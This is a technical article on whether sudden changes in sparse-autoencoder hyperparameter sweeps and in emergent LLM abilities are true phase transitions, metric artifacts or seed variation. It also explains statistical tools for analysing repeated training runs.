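# Telling real phase transitions from smooth change in hyperparameter sweeps of interpretability tools

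## Sparse autoencoders, sweeps and four explanations of a sudden change

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, that are hard for people to interpret. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions from data and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them. Many of these directions match something a person can name, such as references to a programming language. This has made the SAE the most widely used tool for splitting a network's activations into readable parts.

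Before training a sparse autoencoder, researchers must choose its settings, most importantly the number of directions in the dictionary and how many can be active at once. They usually do this with a sweep, a series of training runs that differ in one or a few settings. Sometimes two neighbouring settings produce very different dictionaries, and people call this a phase transition, a term from physics. But the term has an exact meaning, and other causes can produce the same sudden change in a plot of the sweep.

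### Why the dictionary has to be large

A feature, in what follows, is a concept or direction that the studied network itself uses. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the theory and evidence for this condition, which goes by the name of superposition. Two features can share a single number, for instance, if the network writes one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. The two cancel only when both are present, and if both are rare that hardly ever happens. With more dimensions the arithmetic is similar. If feature *i* has value fᵢ and direction wᵢ, then reading the activation along wᵢ gives

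fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over the other features *j*.

The sum is interference from directions that overlap with wᵢ, and it stays small as long as few features are present at once. But this packing makes single neurons hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An SAE is meant to separate the packed features, so it needs more directions than the activation vector has dimensions.

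### What an SAE computes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, give the standard design. In slightly different letters, for an activation vector x, it is

z = ReLU(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The top line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a learned matrix U, adds a bias b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is one latent, and the number of latents, M, is the dictionary size. Each column of D is the direction for one latent, and the decoder sums these columns, weighted by how active their latents are. The loss has one term for reconstruction error and one for the total activity in z, and the sparsity penalty λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

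That loss does not include L0, the average number of latents active on one input. L0 instead results from training with the λ the researcher picks. Shi and colleagues explain that this design also pushes activations below their proper size, because the penalty falls when activations shrink, even if the same latents stay active.

Later designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at k. BatchTopK makes the same selection over a whole batch of inputs, so k is an average and a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold. Its loss penalises the number of active latents, which changes in steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) note in *A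 Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the designers therefore substitute a smoothed version of the step.

The horizontal axis of a "sparsity sweep" therefore depends on the SAE design. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sweeps six values of λ, from 0.012 to 0.060, for its ReLU SAEs, but sets k or a target L0 to 80 and 160 for the other designs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which works with artificial data, uses a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

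### Dead, split and absorbing latents

A dead latent never activates on the evaluation data, or within some window of it. The length of the window is a convention, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Tang and colleagues construct a small example with two features and two latents, in which one latent responds to both features and the other to neither. The decoder's best output is then the average of the two feature directions, which leaves a total error of 1, while a perfect SAE would have 0. Small changes to the encoder alone or the decoder alone don't reduce this error, so training can stall there.

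The busy latent in that example is polysemantic, meaning it represents more than one concept. Monosemanticity is the degree to which a latent represents a single concept. A latent that responds to references to a programming language and little else is highly monosemantic, and more so if artificially raising its activity makes the model write more code.

In feature splitting, a single latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. A small dictionary may have one latent for the apostrophe, for example, while a larger one has several, each for the apostrophe in a particular context. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, in which a latent for words that begin with S did not activate on the word "short". A latent for "short" activated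 instead, and its decoder direction already included some of the "begins with S" direction. Using one active latent in place of two lowers the sparsity term without making reconstruction worse.

### What a sweep looks like

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs on two language models, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists six sparsity levels and a total of 252 SAEs, which means one training run for each combination. Dictionary size quadruples at each step in this grid, but grids that double are also common. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares k = 40, 80, 160 and 320. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) doubles both dictionary size and L0, though it averages every cell over several seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

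Sweeps include so few runs largely because each SAE takes so much compute to train and test. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE in Karvonen's suite is trained on 500 million tokens, and the full set of tests takes nearly two hours for a 16,000-latent dictionary on a single graphics card. Working with artificial data takes less compute. *SynthSAEBench* reports 15 to 20 minutes of training per SAE, which made it practical to run five seeds at every L0 between 15 and 45.

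A coarse grid hides the shape of a change. If a sweep tests k = 80 and k = 160 but nothing in between, the plot looks the same whether the results changed over a single step of k or over all eighty.

### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Physicists call the quantity they vary, such as temperature, the control parameter. The order parameter is a measured quantity that takes clearly different values on the two sides of a transition, such as the magnetisation of iron. In a sweep, the control parameter is λ, k or M. The choice of order parameter is less obvious, but two candidates are the share of latents that are dead and the share that are monosemantic.

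A phase transition is a singularity, a point where the curve of some quantity has a true jump or kink. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, distinguishes two kinds. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps. In a cold magnet, for example, the magnetisation flips direction as the outside magnetic field passes through zero. At a continuous transition, the order parameter's curve bends sharply but does not jump. This happens when a magnet with no outside field cools past its critical temperature and its magnetisation starts to grow from exactly zero.

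Kadanoff adds that, strictly speaking, no finite system has a phase transition. Physicists derive a magnet's properties from a sum with one exponential term for every possible arrangement of its atoms. A finite sum of smooth, positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, which determines the measurable quantities. A break requires infinitely many terms, so a finite magnet has a smooth curve that gets steeper as the magnet gets bigger.

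A crossover is a steep change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. For example, suppose N atomic magnets can each point up or down in a field of strength h (measured relative to temperature). If they do not interact, their average direction is tanh(h), whatever N is. If they must all point the same way, the average is tanh(Nh). At h = 0.01, the independent magnets always average 0.01, while the locked ones average 0.76 when N is 100 and practically 1 when N is 10,000. As N grows, the locked magnets' curve approaches a true jump at h = 0. The independent magnets' curve also seems to jump there if it is plotted from h = −100 to h = 100.

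A dramatic change in nature can be a smooth crossover. In the hot early universe, a plasma of quarks and gluons gave way to protons and other bound particles over a narrow range of temperature. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, simulated this change in boxes of three volumes, the largest five times the smallest. At a real transition, the peak in the system's response would have grown dramatically with volume. The peak did not grow this way, so they concluded that the change was a crossover. *Symmetry, Confinement and the phase diagram of QCD* (2009) objects that no calculation at finite volume and finite resolution can establish this. The objection is logically correct, since a still larger box might behave differently, but it applies equally to claims that a transition exists. The trend across sizes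 is evidence, though not proof. A single curve at one size shows no such trend, and we cannot tell from its steepness whether the change is a transition or a crossover.

Applying these definitions to SAEs takes some care. Zhao holds that claims about phase transitions in neural networks remain qualitative until someone specifies an order parameter and the limit in which the system grows. A magnet has an obvious size, but the size of an SAE could be the number of latents, the dimension of the activation vectors, or the number of features in the network. A sweep over M already uses the number of latents as its control parameter.

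A second difficulty is that Kadanoff's argument concerns averages over all arrangements, whereas training searches for one solution with a low loss, and the best solution can jump even in a small system. Zhao describes a landscape with two valleys. Its shape changes smoothly, but the best solution jumps when the other valley becomes the deeper one. A single latent might well switch roles in this way at some exact value of λ. However, most plots from sweeps show averages over thousands of latents. If each latent switches at its own λ, the average changes smoothly, and it jumps only if a sizeable share of them switch together. The question about size is then whether the switches fall within an ever narrower range of λ as the dictionary and the number of features grow.

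### Four explanations

Imagine a sweep with one TopK SAE at each of k = 40, 80, 160 and 320, and some test that labels every latent monosemantic or not. The shares that pass are 82%, 80%, 35% and 33%. (The numbers are invented.)

The drop could be a phase transition. If so, it should get sharper in larger systems and settle at a specific value of the swept hyperparameter, and other measures of the dictionary would probably change abruptly there too.

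The change could also be steep but smooth. In that case, extra runs at k = 100, 120 and 140 would give intermediate values, and making the system larger would leave the slope roughly the same. The extra runs alone would not settle the question, because a transition in a finite system also looks smooth on a fine enough grid.

The jump could also come from the way the plot was made. Perhaps the test gives each latent a continuous score with a pass mark of 0.70, and typical scores slid from 0.72 to 0.68. The share of latents that pass could then drop sharply even though the scores changed little. The choice of horizontal axis can also create a jump. In a ReLU sweep, L0 might fall sharply as λ passes a certain value, while the dictionary's other properties change smoothly with L0. The same SAEs would then show a sudden change when plotted against λ and a gradual one when plotted against L0.

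The remaining possibility is a mixture of outcomes across seeds. Suppose training produces either a good dictionary or a bad one, and the chance of a good one falls evenly across the four settings, from 80% to 60%, 40% and 20%. A sweep with one run per setting will then show a single clean step from good to bad about 54% of the time, even though the underlying probability changes gradually.

How much results vary between seeds depends on the quantity measured. In the smallest setting of *Beyond SAEs*, with L0 near 32, the reconstruction score of ReLU SAEs was the same across seeds to two decimal places. The dictionaries agreed less well, with a score of 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical. Many of the usual quality scores vary far more than reconstruction does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four close variants of one design with three seeds each,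 and on nine of the metrics a different variant came first for each seed. Some of the noise comes from the scoring itself. When Chanin scored one fixed SAE five times, the results of one test, which averaged 0.094, varied so much that two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

More than one explanation can apply to the same jump. Zhao makes this point about the sudden abilities of large language models, where a real internal change and a pass-or-fail score may both contribute. The same could be true of SAEs.

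Whether the change is a transition or smooth affects whether a right sparsity setting exists. If a transition separates good dictionaries from bad ones, an SAE on the wrong side has the wrong setting, and researchers can look for the boundary and try to predict where it will lie for the next model. If the change is smooth, sparsity is a trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues interpret their sweep as a trade-off. Low L0 often helped human interpretability, while high L0 gave better reconstruction and less absorption. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise because no single value was best for every task. Shi and colleagues cite other work which concludes that many commonly used SAEs have their L0 set too low, a claim that is hard to make without assuming some correct value.

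Dictionary size, M, raises the same issue. If splitting began at a definite M, that value might indicate how many features the network has. If latents just keep dividing as the dictionary grows, M is more like a level of detail, chosen to suit the job. If the jump came from a pass-fail cutoff or an unlucky seed, it is no reason to prefer one setting over its neighbour. Repeating the runs on either side of the gap would then be a better use of resources than a larger sweep.

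## Emergent abilities: how a metric can create a jump

A dispute about large language models shows how a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump. It began with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did much better. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

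Wei and colleagues described this pattern as a phase transition, with model size as the control parameter. The analogy with physics is loose. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a physical transition depends on a parameter such as temperature, not on scale.

The evidence also came from few models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) repeats a well-known example, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The last step looks like a jump, but the largest model is 13 times the size of the middle one, and the family has no model in between.

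### Exact match

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the models improve smoothly and the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, an answer counts only if every token is right, so the expected score is p to the power L. For L = 20:

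| p | Expected wrong tokens, 20(1 − p) | Exact-match score, p²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as p rises. The exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises steeply, gaining 46 percentage points as p goes from 0.95 to 0.99. Its slope is L times p to the power L − 1, which is about 0.3 at p = 0.80 and 16.5 at p = 0.99. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

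To connect p with model size, they assume that the loss per token, −ln p, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. The exact-match score is then exp(−A/Nᵃ), where a sets how fast the loss falls and A is proportional to L. The addition results fit this formula well. A curve of this form through the smallest model's 1% and the largest model's 80% gives about 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 8%. These results can be explained without a break, though three points are too few to establish the formula.

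How steep the curve looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Longer answers make the rise steeper when the curve is plotted against p. When it is plotted against the logarithm of N, they shift the curve toward larger models without changing its shape, because L affects only A. More of the small models therefore fall on the flat part of the curve.

A small test set can make the model look as if it has no ability at all in that flat part. At p = 0.80 the true score is just over 1%, so a test of 50 questions has a 56% chance of finding no correct answers. A researcher who saw a score of zero would conclude that the model cannot do the task, although it gets four out of five tokens right.

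### Pass marks

How sharp a jump a pass mark produces depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose the items in a test have scores that form a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and an item passes if its score exceeds t. The share that passes is

Φ((m − t)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the invented sweep described earlier, typical scores slid from 0.72 to 0.68 around a pass mark of 0.70. If σ is 0.10, the share falls from 58% to 42%. If σ is 0.02, it falls from 84% to 16%, and if σ is 0.005, it falls from nearly everything to nearly nothing. The mean moves by 0.04 in all three cases. A pass mark therefore produces a jump only when most items have similar scores and cross it together.

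This artifact can even resemble the sharpening that physicists look for. If items differ only through measurement noise, and each score is an average of n measurements, then σ shrinks as 1/√n. The pass rate therefore gets steeper as n grows, while the mean changes as gradually as before. A sweep that labels SAE latents as passing or failing could show this effect, so the distribution of raw scores is worth reporting alongside the pass rate.

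### The evidence for a mirage

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with four GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, scores for answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to get the right answer. Under this metric, the improvement was gradual. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

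Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. The objection is fair when judging whether a model is useful yet, because users need exact sums. It matters less for deciding whether the model itself changed abruptly, because a model can gradually get more digits right before it gets whole sums right.

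The small number of models is a more serious weakness. The two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, so we cannot tell from the data whether the curve between them is smooth, whatever the metric. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular even across the sizes that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

The second body of evidence is a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergent abilities under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled list, over 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. If the models had changed abruptly, the jumps should have appeared under most reasonable metrics. But the 92% is hard to interpret alone, because widely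 used metrics would show more jumps of any kind. Some jumps will also appear by chance, since a search across at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families covers close to 90,000 combinations.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in vision models. They trained ordinary autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, on small photographs. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten digits and characters by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly.

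These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump in a smoothly improving system, but not that a metric created any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that language models may still have emergent abilities. In a preprint caption, they wrote that the chosen metrics create emergent abilities, but they softened this in the published version to say that the metrics can explain them.

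In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks that require written answers. The jumps remained under these scores, which included BLEU and ROUGE, two measures of overlap with a reference text. However, Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that BLEU and one version of ROUGE fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. A partial-credit score can therefore rule out an artifact only if it changes roughly in proportion to the underlying error.

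In the 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct answer and has no cutoff. The loss improved even for small models whose scores were flat, as the mirage explanation predicts. But on the written-answer tasks, the loss curve also had an "elbow" where improvement sped up, at about the model size where the scores began to rise. This is harder to dismiss as an effect of the metric.

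### Tipping points in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put pre-training loss (the average prediction error over the training text) on the horizontal axis instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them much more closely spaced points than a handful of finished models would have.

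On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems.

For the exam questions, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct option showed the same tipping point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities, began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task. With four options, a model that always gives option A 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75 (lower is better). The first model could therefore halve its score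 by becoming less confident, without getting any better at answering the questions.

This matters for the earlier evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues, who made jumps in LaMDA's performance disappear by using the Brier score. Du and colleagues reply that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, though they had to assume how the scores were normalised. A continuous metric can therefore hide a change by mixing it with a different kind of improvement.

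Du and colleagues answer the narrow objection, at least for the exam questions, where the flat stretch remains even when the score has no cutoff. For the word problems they report only exact match, so the objection still applies there. They also do not show a jump. They write that performance "gradually climbs" after the tipping point, which would make that point a kink at most. Their statistics are correlation coefficients, which cannot distinguish a kink from a smooth bend.

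A smooth bend could also come from the task. Suppose a four-option question takes five reasoning steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability q, and the model guesses if any step fails. The probability of a correct answer is then 0.25 + 0.75q⁵. As q rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this probability goes from 25% to 27%, 38% and 69%. The curve is nearly flat at first and then climbs, even though the steps improve steadily and the metric is continuous. It is unknown whether exam questions work like this, but a continuous score for the final answer cannot rule it out.

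Comparing models of different sizes gives some evidence against a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Du and colleagues found that these models follow the same curve when performance is plotted against loss. If parameter count is the right measure of system size, a transition should be sharper in larger models. Their result makes loss a useful predictor, although Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models with matching loss behaved very differently after a shift in the data.

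### Averages that hide jumps

Replacing a pass-fail score with a smooth average can cause the opposite error, hiding real jumps. When latents each switch at a different λ, their average changes smoothly. Similarly, if a thousand of a model's skills each appear abruptly, at evenly spread thresholds, their average rises in an almost straight line. The curve shows how the thresholds are distributed, but not how abruptly each skill appears.

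Language models may work somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that language data consists of many separate skills, or "quanta", and that larger networks learn more of them. The overall loss could then fall smoothly while performance on a task that needs a particular combination of skills improves suddenly. This fits a finding by Ganguli and colleagues, cited in Berti's survey, that total loss declines predictably while performance on tasks such as three-digit addition and program synthesis jumps. So a smooth loss curve is only weak evidence that nothing inside the model changed abruptly.

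Averages can also cancel opposite trends. According to Berti and colleagues, as models grow, performance on easy and hard questions can follow curves that bend in opposite directions, so the combined score seems flat.

We can tell whether each part jumps or they all change smoothly together by looking at their individual scores at a setting where the average is about 0.5. If each part jumps, about half the scores will be near 0 and half near 1, with a standard deviation close to 0.5. If the parts change smoothly together, most scores will be near 0.5, with a standard deviation close to 0. This test needs a continuous score for every part, since right-or-wrong grades are always 0 or 1. In an SAE sweep, that means keeping each latent's score at each setting, not only the mean.

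### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. One response has been to include the metric in the definition of emergence. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, metric and prompt together. This avoids a false claim about the model alone, but it leaves open what happened inside the model.

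The newer evidence is mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Averaging may have hidden jumps, because a curve fitted across thousands of models could be smooth even if every model family gained the ability suddenly, but at a different size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the much larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not.

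By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in validation loss, a continuous metric. The experiment mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text, and a transition appeared both when model size varied and when the share of biographies varied. Below a critical share, the model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after training on each fact thousands of times. This is better evidence of a real transition than a jump on a public benchmark, because the experimenters controlled the data and measured one kind of knowledge without a pass/fail threshold. Berti and colleagues also cite experiments in which runs that differ only in random seed split into a successful group and a failing one.

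In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that a performance curve cannot show whether an ability is emergent. They say a claim of emergence needs evidence of a new internal mechanism that explains the behaviour and is simpler than the full set of weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard and note that researchers have not yet applied it to most of the 137 emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

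## Repeated training runs: when a jump is a change in the odds

Most of the curves in the dispute over emergent abilities have a single training run behind each point. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained up to hundreds of models at each size. Each run either learned a skill or did not, and the chance of learning it often rose gradually with size. A curve drawn through single runs can therefore jump even though only the odds of learning the skill have changed.

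### Hundreds of seeds at each size

The cleanest experiments use small transformers trained from scratch. In the counting task, the model sees two numbers and writes out every number from one to the other. In the addition task, it writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with hints that mark each digit's position. Counting models train on lengths up to 30 and are tested at 60, and addition models train on lengths up to 35 and are tested at 40, so a model passes only if its rule works on longer sequences than it saw in training. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and the width of each layer separately. At each size, they trained models from 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

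At many sizes, the addition scores form two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumps at a certain size, but the share of runs that get more than 20% of answers right rises gradually, except from two layers to three, and so does the average score of those runs.

Suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success rises in equal steps over six settings. The last two columns show two possible sweeps with one run per setting.

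| Setting | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | Sweep A | Sweep B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 26% | 27% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 42% | 41% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 74% | 68% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 90% | 82% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The mean rises in a straight line, while the most common score jumps between settings 3 and 4. With one run per setting, 44% of sweeps show a single clean jump, but only a third of those jumps fall between settings 3 and 4. In 55% of sweeps, the score drops back at least once.

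Reporting the median of several runs does not solve the problem. At setting 3, the median is a success 38% of the time with three runs, but only about 21% of the time with 25. The jump in the median gets sharper as researchers add seeds, even though the odds of success at each setting stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues found real examples of such differences. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 has a sudden breakthrough, while the curve for seed 205 is close to a straight line. Using the same seed for models of different sizes does not give them related starting points, so each curve is a series of independent draws.

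A change in the odds of success can even look like a decline. When the counting models got wider at a fixed depth, their mean score fell and then rose again. The average among successful runs kept rising, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

### Language models and grammar

Training a large language model from scratch dozens of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues simulated independent runs. They took two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixes of news text and MMLU exam questions. The main experiments used 80 different reinitialisations for each mix.

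When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At a 10% share, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or above. Above a 20% share, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently scored that well at a 10% share.

Guessing scores 25% on these four-option questions, so a score near zero means a model did not produce valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format, and it is little evidence of what the model knows. The runs also start with identical lower layers, so they may vary less than runs from scratch would.

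The odds can also change abruptly. In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one, which is correct in English. They varied the share of other training sentences whose structure favours the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, the mean score over 80 seeds jumped from near zero to about 80%. The runs still fell into two clusters, so finding two clusters does not rule out a sharp threshold in the odds.

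### Why a continuous score keeps the clusters

If a pass mark had created the clusters, they should merge under a continuous score. To check this, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on the worst-predicted token in each test sequence. Averaging over all tokens would have hidden the failures, because a model can get a sum wrong while predicting most of its digits well.

The addition runs still formed two clusters, probably because they had learned different things. A run that learned a general rule predicts every digit well, while a run without one assigns a low probability to at least one correct digit, and few runs end up in between.

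Even a continuous score can turn one group of runs into two peaks if it has limits at both ends, because runs can pile up near those limits. For example, if the log-odds of a correct token, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a bell curve across runs, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities p will have two peaks. Loss is a better check because it has no upper limit where failed runs could pile up. On the counting task, the failed cluster was more spread out under loss than under accuracy, so some of the cluster's sharpness under accuracy probably came from accuracy's floor at zero.

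The distribution of loss on the exam questions also had more than one peak at the 10% mix, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). At the 5% mix, models with accuracy near zero still fell into separate groups by loss. The general language-modelling loss had a single smooth peak across 80 seeds, so the clusters are not a general result of restarting the top layers.

### Minimum capacity

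The cluster of successful runs appears abruptly. On the counting task, every one-layer model was nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60, regardless of width. On addition, highly successful runs first appeared at three layers when depth varied, and at two attention heads per layer when width varied.

A network below this minimum capacity is presumably too small to compute the general rule, so it can't learn the rule with any seed. Once the network is large enough, a run that learns the rule gets a high score, so the new cluster forms far from the old one instead of slowly splitting off. Just above the minimum, most runs still fail, and the most common score jumps only at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum capacity.

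Even 200 failures in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.5%, so the odds of success below the minimum may be tiny rather than zero. In physics, two peaks are also a sign of a first-order transition, but only if they persist as the system grows. These experiments do not test that.

### Tools for repeated runs

Hartigan's dip test checks whether a set of scores has more than one peak. The dip is the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the scores and the closest cumulative curve with a single peak. For two tight, distant clusters, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller cluster. The 5% significance cutoff is roughly 0.47/√n for n runs. An even split gives a dip of 0.25, so about ten runs are usually enough. If the smaller cluster has only a tenth of the runs, the dip is 0.05, and it takes about 90 runs just to reach the cutoff. Overlapping clusters also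 need more runs, over 100 for two equal bell curves whose centres are four standard deviations apart. With three runs, the test can never reject a single peak.

A two-component mixture describes the distribution of scores s as

(1 − π) f₀(s) + π f₁(s),

where π is the chance of success, and f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of failed and successful scores. This separates two reasons why a mean can rise: more runs succeed, or successful runs get better. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler version with a fixed cutoff between failure and success, which works well if few runs score near the cutoff. A fitted mixture has two components even when the data have one peak, so researchers should compare it with a single-component fit. The standard error of π is √(π(1 − π)/n). At π = 0.5, that is 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 with 100. To distinguish a 40% chance of success from a 60% chance reliably,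 a researcher needs about 100 runs at each setting.

Wasserstein distance measures how far the whole distribution moves between two settings. To compute it from equal numbers of runs, we sort both sets of scores and pair them by rank. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* uses the root mean square of the paired differences. Zhao and colleagues measured the distance from the score distribution at each size to the one at the largest size. This distance fell sharply where successful runs first appeared and more gradually when the most common score jumped.

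If the two clusters stay g apart while the chance of success goes from p to q, this distance is g√|p − q|. The square root magnifies small differences, including noise. Two batches of 80 runs from the same setting, where success and failure are equally likely, are typically almost a quarter of g apart, so several hundred runs per setting are desirable. Averaging the absolute differences instead gives g|p − q|, which cuts the typical noise to about 6% of g.

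A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain a statistic is. The researcher draws n runs from the original n, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Around 20 runs is a sensible minimum, since three runs allow only ten different resamples. The method also fails if every run fails, because every resample then fails too and the interval has zero width. By an exact calculation, three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. For SAEs, the units to resample are whole runs, because resampling the thousands of latents in one SAE gives a narrow interval that leaves out the variation between seeds.

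### How SAE dictionaries differ between seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures how far SAE dictionaries agree across seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They paired the latents one to one, separately for the encoder and the decoder, to maximise the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

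Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so interpretability does not guarantee that a latent will reappear.

The distribution of similarities has two peaks, one for close matches and one for poor ones. The peaks are clusters of latents within a pair of runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues found clusters of whole runs. For SAEs, we can therefore ask how likely a particular latent is to reappear in another run.

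In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated those odds with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of the reference SAE's latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% in at most 5%.

A latent that fails to reappear may still reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also occupy a shared, lower-dimensional region, which fits this explanation but does not prove it for every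 latent.

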